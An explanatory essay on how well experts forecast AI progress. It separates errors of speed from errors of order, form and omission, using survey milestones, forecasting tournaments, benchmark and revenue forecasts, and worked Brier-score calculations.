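# Were AI experts surprised by the speed of progress or by what actually happened?

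## The difference between an error of speed and an error of kind

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Their combined answers gave an even chance that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee by about 2022, and match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, by about 2050. The mathematics came first. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an AI system solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 contest. The following year, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) reported that a robot built for folding towels worked at 68% of a human's rate.

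If the researchers had simply expected everything sooner, their forecasts would have been more accurate for mathematics and less accurate for laundry. Most discussion of whether AI surprised the experts overlooks this and considers only pace. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the pace of progress in language models had surprised experts. (A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and do tasks.) Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The obvious correction is to move all the dates earlier, but that doesn't help someone who prepared for the wrong events, or for the right ones in the wrong order.

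### Definitions

An error of speed occurs when the forecast event happens, but earlier or later than predicted. A clear example is Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 97% on it in 2030. AI scored 94% by September 2026, so the forecast was roughly right about the score but more than three years too late.

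An error of kind is one that would remain even if every predicted date were moved by the same amount. It can be a mistake about the order of events, a mistake about the form they took, or a failure to list an outcome that occurred.

An error of order occurs when abilities arrive in a different sequence from the one predicted. The Putnam and the laundry fit this description fairly well. Axiom's system solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time and the other four afterwards. The best of the 4,335 human entrants scored 110 points out of 120, and the median entrant scored 2, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), published by the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest. A strict grader who counted only the problems solved in time might therefore date the machine's victory a little after December 2025. The order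 would still be the same, because by October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The laundry robot that DeGeurin describes folds only towels, and several companies had already spent years on the problem, so the delay is not due to a lack of effort.

An error of form occurs when an ability arrives in a different sort of system, or by a different route, from the one expected. Axiom's staff made a small one about a Putnam problem involving circles through coloured points in the plane. They thought this sort of geometry could require a dedicated geometry engine, which their system lacked. The system solved the problem using only symbols, and the company's mathematicians had to sketch the figure by hand to follow the proof.

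An unlisted outcome is an event that no forecast question or scenario had named. The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, each describing a task whose first achievement by AI can be dated. One was writing a school essay, and several others were answering different kinds of factual questions, each with its own forecast. The essayist Scott Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that six years later judges ruled that ChatGPT, a language model OpenAI had released to the public, met five of the milestones. A grader can credit those five one at a time. But none of the 32 milestones described a single program that would meet several of the others, so the arrival of such a program did not itself affect the forecasters' score on that list.

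### A toy example

Suppose a forecaster gives waiting times, in years, for three tasks, and then imagine two ways in which history might go.

| Task | Forecast | Arrival, first history | Arrival, second history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 16 |

In the first history, every task arrives in half the predicted time. Halving every predicted time would correct the whole forecast, so this is a pure error of speed. In the second history, A takes twice as long as predicted, B takes half as long, and C arrives on time. The forecast is neither too early nor too late on average, but it gets the order of A and B wrong.

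A logarithmic scale makes the distinction exact. If *f* is the forecast wait and *a* is the actual one, each error can be measured as log₂(*a*/*f*), which counts doublings. An error of +1 means that the task took twice as long as forecast, and −1 means that it took half as long. All three errors in the first history are −1. In the second they are +1, −1 and 0, which average zero. Multiplying every forecast by the same number shifts all the errors by the same amount, so it can remove their average but not the differences between them. Measured in years, the misses in the first history are 2, 4 and 8, which look unequal even though halving every forecast would correct all three.

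The same calculation works for the actual forecasts. The Putnam result came about 9.5 years after the survey, against a forecast of 33.8 years, an error of about −1.8. Laundry folding was forecast to take 5.6 years and still hadn't been achieved after about 10.5, at the end of 2026, so its error is already +0.9 and growing. Shortening the laundry forecast by the proportion needed to correct the Putnam date would have moved the predicted arrival of laundry-folding robots in shops to around the start of 2018.

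Now suppose another event, D, happens in year 3 and matters more than A, B and C together. Nobody forecast D, so there is no *f* to put into the formula. A forecaster who correctly predicted the month of A, B and C but never thought of D still gets a perfect score.

### Where the line blurs

An error of order is also a set of unequal errors of speed. B overtakes A in the second history because their errors differ by two doublings, while their forecasts were only one doubling apart. Smaller differences can leave the order unchanged. If A, B and C had arrived at 2, 8 and 32 years, the order would have been right but the spacing wrong, and no single factor would have corrected all the dates. It seems fairest to call that uneven speed and to reserve "error of order" for cases where one task overtakes another. The verdict also depends on how many milestones were forecast, since someone who forecasts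 only one cannot get the order wrong.

Reversals are worth counting if they show a pattern. If the early and late arrivals are scattered at random, they may just be noise in individual guesses. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. Errors that cluster by field like this suggest that the forecasters were wrong about what is hard for machines, and a better guess about overall pace would not have corrected that.

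Errors of kind are harder to identify, because they can look like errors of speed or go unrecorded. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a program with a geometry engine will solve Putnam geometry problems in 2030, and a program without one solves them in 2025. A grader who cares only whether the problems were solved will mark the forecast as five years too late. A grader who follows the exact wording will leave it open. If a program with a geometry engine then solves the problems in 2030, the second grader will mark the forecast as exactly right, even though the problems were first solved five years earlier.

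Question writers can guard against this by specifying what form the achievement must take. For the board game Go, Grace and colleagues set the milestone as beating the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played, which excludes a program that wins through sheer volume of practice. They noted that the program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his lifetime. Most of their other milestones leave the machine's design open, so a forecast date can be right or wrong without showing whether the forecaster had the right kind of machine in mind.

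### Scoring a forecast

Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI models. A forecaster can predict a score for a given date, and anyone can check it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an exercise in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

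Other forecasts are probabilities that some event will happen, and for these the usual grade is the Brier score: the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 2022 tournament supplies real numbers for an example. It brought together experts in various fields and superforecasters, which is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. One question concerned when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On that question alone the scores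 are:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Had AI failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, which is almost perfect. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A fair grade requires many questions, though, because one good forecast can offset much of the penalty for a bad one. If a forecaster who scored 0.955 on one question also gave 90% to something that did happen, the second forecast would score 0.01 and bring the average down to about 0.48. For comparison, Levermore gives 0.33 as the score for picking probabilities at random.

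The Brier score alone cannot separate errors of speed from errors of order. A forecaster might give Olympiad gold a low probability because they expect all of AI to move slowly or because they expect mathematics to come after many other things, and the penalty is the same. To tell the two apart, a grader has to change the forecasts and score them again. Levermore did this for the 2016 survey by moving all the dates by a common factor and, separately, by shuffling them among the milestones. No such change brings D from the toy example into the score, because the score averages only the questions on the list.

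### Why only dated records count

Hindsight bias is a problem with simply asking experts now whether they were surprised, because people tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* reports that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called this the "knew-it-all-along" effect. In the experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions, regardless of which instructions came first.

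People also misremember their own expectations. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, researchers recorded participants' expectations, told them an outcome and then asked them to recall what they had expected. Their recollections had shifted towards the outcome. Yet the same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning of it than before. So a person may falsely remember having half expected something and also feel that nobody could have foreseen it. A researcher looking back in 2026 on the expectations of 2016 could err in either direction, whereas a forecast they wrote down in 2016 would not have changed.

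The forecast also has to be specific. Someone who predicted in 2016 that machines would soon do creative work could claim success after almost any decade by pointing to whichever essays, songs or pictures machines had produced. Grace and colleagues asked about an essay for a high-school history class that would receive high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, which is much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

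Grading these forecasts always leaves some room for judgment. Levermore counted ten of the 32 milestones as met by early 2023 but allowed for anything from seven to fifteen, and Alexander, grading the same list, called the job "hard and subjective". Part of the difficulty is that the respondents were predicting when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within about three years, and by Alexander's count it still had not done so after more than twice that time. The game may be harder for machines than it looks, or nobody with enough money may have chosen to try, in which case the forecast could still have been right.

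### Which evidence can detect which error

Surveys that attach dates to a fixed list of milestones can reveal errors of speed and order, but they miss anything not on the list. Forecasting tournaments on benchmark scores and company revenue mostly measure errors of speed. Written scenarios describe whole sequences of events and the systems involved, so a grader can check them for all types of error, including omissions. Older theories of what is hard for machines can reveal errors of order, and documents about how people expected to build AI can reveal errors of form. Testimony can reveal surprises that nobody had thought to put on a list, but hindsight bias makes it the least reliable of these sources. Scaling experiments measure how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power, and they test whether anyone could have predicted a new ability from smaller models.

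## Surveys that asked researchers to date a fixed list of milestones

The 2016 survey behind the Putnam and laundry forecasts was the first of four. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, repeated it with almost the same questions in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in 2024. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The repetition lets anyone grading the forecasts compare each set of dates with events and see how the dates moved from one survey to the next.

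AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 that meant two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |

With response rates this low, it matters who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared people who did and did not reply in 2023. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people working in industry were also underrepresented. Only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when machines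 would reach human level, so enthusiasts for the subject probably did not dominate the sample. But the figure also suggests that many respondents worked out their answers on the spot.

### What the researchers had to date

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible for a well-resourced lab. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each person only a few tasks. In 2023 each person got four, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

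The descriptions are detailed. A program has to beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time using only video of the screen, not the strategy game's internal data. Another system has to produce a complete song, as an audio file, that is good enough to reach the American top 40. Eight of the 32 tasks involve playing games or explaining how a program plays them. Three require a robot body, two are mathematical, and about a dozen concern speech, text or code. The rest cover images, music, sorting and the discovery of physical laws in a simulated world.

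### Grading the 2016 answers

Levermore graded the 2016 answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A lab may need up to a year to build something that has become feasible, so Levermore used the researchers' expectations for the first five and a half years. They had expected about nine milestones in that time, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Alexander compared the date by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance with the date it was achieved, and found six forecasts too early and six too late. By either method, the researchers had the overall pace about right.

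To calculate a Brier score, Levermore took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had arrived. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, it counted as a 10% forecast. This rounds most of the probabilities down and makes the researchers look a little worse than they were. The resulting score was 0.19. However, another posting of the same analysis, Levermore (2023), has the same date and puts the score at 0.21. That posting lists every forecast and verdict, so anyone can redo the sum:

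- Six tasks with a 10% forecast happened: 6 × 0.81 = 4.86
- Seven tasks had a 50% forecast: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
- The other 19 turned out as the researchers thought likely: 19 × 0.01 = 0.19
- Total: 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 = 0.21

The list therefore supports 0.21. It also shows where the researchers went wrong, because six tasks account for more than two thirds of the penalty. One is producing a video of a scene from a new angle. The other five have words or code as their output: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. This fits the split between fields that Levermore noticed, and Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes the same pattern.

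### Shifting and shuffling the dates

Levermore then tested whether different forecasts would have scored better, first by multiplying every waiting time by the same number. This keeps the tasks in the same order, so it tests only whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall. If AI as a whole had been running ahead of the forecasts, earlier dates would have improved the score, but neither earlier nor later dates did. Making every wait 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.26 or 0.27. (The posting's summary and main text disagree about which figure belongs to which direction.) The other posting gives 0.29 for the shorter waits. Recalculating from its list gives about 0.24 for longer waits and 0.25 for shorter ones, both still worse than 0.21.

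The second change was to shuffle the forecasts, so that each task received the dates meant for a randomly chosen task. This keeps the overall pace the same, since the same number of milestones should still happen by 2023, but removes the researchers' opinion about which tasks would come first. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the originals, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

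But 0.31 came from a single, unlucky random shuffle of the listed forecasts. The average score over every possible shuffle is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did, so their order was probably better than chance, but not by much. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to happen but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

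One reason is that the forecasts hardly ranked the tasks. Fifteen of the 32 had the same even-chance date, exactly ten years after the survey, including writing simple Python code and assembling any Lego set. By Levermore's count, six of the fifteen had been achieved by early 2023. This doesn't count as an error of order, because two tasks with the same date cannot arrive in the wrong sequence, but the forecasts failed to separate the tasks that would soon be achieved from those that wouldn't.

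A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. In February 2023 no machine had matched the best Putnam entrants, so a forecast that this was 35 years away received one of the smallest penalties on the list. Less than three years later, it had become one of the survey's worst forecasts.

### The 2022 answers

The second survey closed in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Alexander graded it, nine milestones had arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 50% chance, and none had arrived late. Eight of the nine had arrived before even the 10% date, which put them outside what Alexander calls the 90% confidence interval.

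"Nine early and none late" is less lopsided than it sounds, because the earliest even-chance date in the 2022 answers was 2024, and no task could yet have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The count of eight is stronger evidence, because a forecaster who gives each of 32 tasks at most a 10% chance of happening by some date should expect at most about three of them to happen by then.

Some of the nine milestones had also happened before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted it for 2027, so they were wrong about what AI could already do. Perhaps they assumed that nothing on a list of future achievements had been done yet, and took the question to mean something harder.

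Alexander checked whether researchers had simply misread the question by looking at the five milestones that ChatGPT met. AI had not achieved these when the survey went out, so they should not have confused anyone. The correct answer was about three months. The researchers answered four, five, five, nine and ten years, much like their answers for the poker and image tasks that AI could already do, so misreading the question can't be the whole explanation.

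The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected AI to solve soonest and the tasks it actually solved, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean the forecasts gave no information about which tasks AI would solve. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so. If they had misjudged only the speed of progress, the correlation would still have been high.

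### Dates that sound reasonable

The 2016 researchers predicted the pace of progress well, but the 2022 researchers predicted it badly even though they had six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that neither group was really forecasting. Someone who has never thought about when AI will write essays may guess a number of years that sounds sensible for a hard but possible task, such as six, and would give the same number in any year. If AI can first do the task in 2023, that guess is one year too early when made in 2016 and five years too late when made in 2022.

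If that is what happened, the even-chance dates should have moved about six years later between the two surveys. If the researchers had stuck to fixed dates, the dates should have stayed the same. The median movement was three years, halfway between. The answers fit the suggestion rather well. In Alexander's list of the 2022 forecasts, 16 of the 32 tasks have an even-chance date of 2027, exactly five years ahead, and six more are exactly ten years ahead. The 2027 group includes the Putnam, laundry and Lego milestones, as well as the poker milestone, which AI had already met. Some of this bunching could be ordinary rounding by researchers who did have a view, but rounding doesn't explain the poker date.

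Researchers did revise some forecasts in response to events. Between 2016 and 2022, the Putnam date moved 24 years earlier, from 2051 to 2027, which was only about a year too late. The date for writing a best-selling novel moved 14 years earlier. After ChatGPT came out, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11. Grace and colleagues put the average change at one year earlier. If researchers had kept predicting the same number of years until each milestone, the dates would have moved about a year later. The changes had a standard deviation of two years across tasks, so the researchers did more than shift every date by the same amount.

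Alexander's explanation makes the good result from 2016 less impressive. Levermore's first test found no error about the speed of progress in those answers, but a group that always puts moderately hard tasks five to ten years away will pass such a test whenever AI happens to solve them five to ten years later. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the researchers knew how fast AI would progress.

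### How much the wording matters

Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on how the question was worded, which suggests that their opinions about the date were not firm. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. But in 2016 the date given a 50% chance was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. In 2023, with a much larger sample, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

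The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the first included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the second came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about those jobs first may well have made respondents more cautious. But nobody has shown that either difference explains a gap of about seventy years.

Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task 17 years away. For respondents who were given a year and asked for the probability, it was 34 years away. This twofold difference is larger than the factor of 1.5 in Levermore's test, so wording alone could make forecasts seem wrong about the speed of progress when they were not, or hide a real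 error.

The question format could also affect the order in which tasks were expected to be achieved. Levermore compared asking for years with asking for probabilities by set years, using ten of the 2016 tasks. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five tasks, earlier ones for two and the same for three. For a top-40 song, respondents who gave years put the chance at 50% within ten years, but those who gave probabilities put it at only 27.5%. Levermore graded only the forecasts given as years, because none of the set years in the other format had arrived yet. The ten-year period ended in the summer of 2026.

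The published dates depend on choices made after the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must use judgment both in fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and in combining the curves. The differences can be small, and for the Putnam milestone in the 2016 survey they don't change the verdict on the forecast. Grace's team combined such curves and got a wait of 33.8 years, while Levermore used the median answer of 35 years.

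### The 2016 list in late 2026

The even-chance date has now passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. The table below covers some of the main ones, with median forecasts from Levermore's list and Alexander's dates for achievements up to 2023. "Open in 2023" means neither grader counted the task as met.

| Field | Task | Even-chance date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2021 |
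| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 |
| Language | Answer factual questions with short answers | 2021 | 2022 |
| Language | Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Language | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Open in 2023 |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | December 2025 |
| Mathematics | Devise and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | Partly met by 2026 |
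| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Games | Explain a program's moves | 2026 | 2022 |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen video | 2021 | Open in 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Open in 2023 |
| Robotics | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not met in 2026 |
| Robotics | Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Open in 2023 |
| Robotics | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | Open in 2023 |

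Some of these verdicts are disputable. Levermore did not count the history essay as met in February 2023, but Alexander dated it to that year. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, but the theorem milestone is only partly met because it requires a system to routinely think up theorems as well as prove them. Several tasks marked as open have probably been achieved since. For example, today's language models can very likely translate as well as a fluent amateur.

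Shortening every wait by the same factor would not correct all these dates. Halving the waits would have made the Python forecast exactly right but left the Putnam forecast about eight years too late. The researchers expected 30 of the other 31 tasks, including laundry, to come before the Putnam.

Language alone is a milder case. AI reached those milestones between five years earlier and one year later than forecast, so most of the forecasts were about right or too cautious, and somewhat earlier dates would have been more accurate. Games are harder to judge. AI reached the poker milestone on time but not the StarCraft one. As with Angry Birds, though, labs may have chosen not to try, especially once language models became more promising.

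### What a fixed list leaves out

Keeping the same 32 tasks makes the surveys comparable, but the list still reflects what interested the field in 2016. A quarter of the tasks involve games. Another milestone is for a program to learn to sort long lists of numbers "the way Neural GPUs can do for addition". Neural GPUs are a type of neural network from 2015 that few people outside the field would recognise now.

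The wording of a milestone can also hide a mistake about the form an ability would take. Two of the milestones describe a machine that answers factual questions better than an expert "having found the answers on the internet". ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released and answered from what it had learned in training. The judges still gave it credit, which seems fair, since the milestones were meant to test the answers. But the record gives only the date, 2022, and doesn't show that ChatGPT found the answers in a different way from the one described in the question.

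AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023. One was to download an open-source language model and train it further to raise its score on some test, with no human help beyond a one-sentence instruction. Others were to find and patch a security flaw in widely used software, and to build a website that takes payments. These are much closer than the earlier tasks to what AI companies now work on. The 2016 and 2022 surveys did not include them, so nobody can say whether researchers would have dated them too late, or thought of them at all.

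A blank space for respondents' own suggestions might not solve the problem if few people use it. In a different part of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven possible AI scenarios deserved, and let them add one of their own. Only 115 did, fewer than one in ten. Three quarters of those 115 thought their scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

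## Tournaments and panels that forecast benchmark scores and revenue

AI Impacts asked researchers for dates that many of them had probably never thought about. Since 2021, other groups have asked people to forecast specific numbers for specific dates, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year. The organizers have often offered prizes or recruited people with good forecasting records. These forecasts can be graded soon after they are made, and with less dispute.

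### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested computer vision, one by having systems recognise what was happening in a video and the other by having them classify small pictures altered to fool them.

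| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. They had predicted a MATH score of 52% for June 2025, and AI reached roughly that level three years early. They expected it to take 3.9 years and it took 0.9, an error of −2.1 on the doubling scale, slightly larger than the error for the Putnam. Getting the level right is less impressive than it sounds, because any forecast that keeps rising will eventually pass 50%. By 2025 models were scoring above 97% on a selection of 500 MATH problems, so the forecast for that year was also far too low.

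The 2022 forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The following year's result is better evidence. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, compared with an original forecast of 21%.

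The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was only about $80 per person for each benchmark. The website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group's members gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

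Moving all the dates earlier would have improved the MATH and MMLU forecasts but worsened the one for altered pictures, where AI improved more slowly than expected. The speed of progress was uneven, as it was in the surveys, with language ahead of other fields.

Steinhardt also published personal forecasts for 2023, with reasons, and both results landed near the middle of the predicted range. The reasons were only partly right. Steinhardt later estimated that about half of the 18-point gain on MATH came from larger and better-balanced models, which the forecast had mentioned, and another 8 points from training a model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. Steinhardt had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but probably through changes in how people use a finished model. This was a small error about how the improvement would happen, and nobody could have found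 it if Steinhardt had published only the numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts discussed earlier come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

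Neither experts nor superforecasters thought the progress AI went on to make was likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts had given the eventual MATH result a 21.4% probability, and superforecasters 9.3%. For MMLU the figures were 25% and 7.2%, and for QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, they were 43.5% and 20.1%. Across these three benchmarks and the Olympiad, the average was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

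The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a general habit of expecting too little change cannot explain their AI forecasts.

The forecasters erred in the same direction on all four AI questions, as they would if they had misjudged the speed of progress. But the questions concerned only reading, knowledge or mathematics. Without a slower field such as robotics for comparison, we can't tell from these questions whether the forecasters also misjudged the order in which AI abilities would arrive.

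The superforecasters raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark during the tournament. Steinhardt notes that they first gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva reached 50% in mid-2022. At least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Continuing the trend would have failed badly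 on MATH, where the best score stayed at about 7% until Minerva appeared.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, an online publication, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast AI progress in 2025. They were very different from the tournament's superforecasters. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had worked in the field for five years or less. The table gives their median forecasts and the results Epoch AI reports.

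| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
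| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Even on Cybench, the worst forecast of the five benchmarks, 70% of the forecasters who gave an 80% range included the actual result. But the near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous best. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

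Revenue was harder to predict, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The error can therefore be split in two:

- out-of-date starting point: 6.4 / 4.7 = 1.36
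- growth underestimated: (30.4 / 6.4) / (16 / 4.7) = 4.75 / 3.40 = 1.40
- both together: 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9, the ratio of the result to the forecast

On this calculation, about half of the miss came from misjudging revenue at the time of the forecast. Epoch AI puts more weight on the extraordinary growth that followed, and notes that many forecasters said they had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

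People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Someone may expect scores to rise quickly but still expect those machines to take longer, because they think high scores mean little outside the test. In that case, the disagreement is about what benchmarks measure, and better forecasts of the scores won't settle it.

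### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants usually give a median and a range, and they write down their reasons.

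The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, both well below the 94% that AI had reached by September 2026. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd points to an AI solution to one of these problems, which OpenAI published in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists but still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, a score AI passed before the end of 2025.

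Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the panel made its forecasts for a somewhat different test. The corrections may explain some of the later rise in scores, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than three years.

The panel also forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, while the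 median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two.

Revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may prove too high. Overall, Todd counts three personal forecasts that were within the stated range and two that were much too slow.

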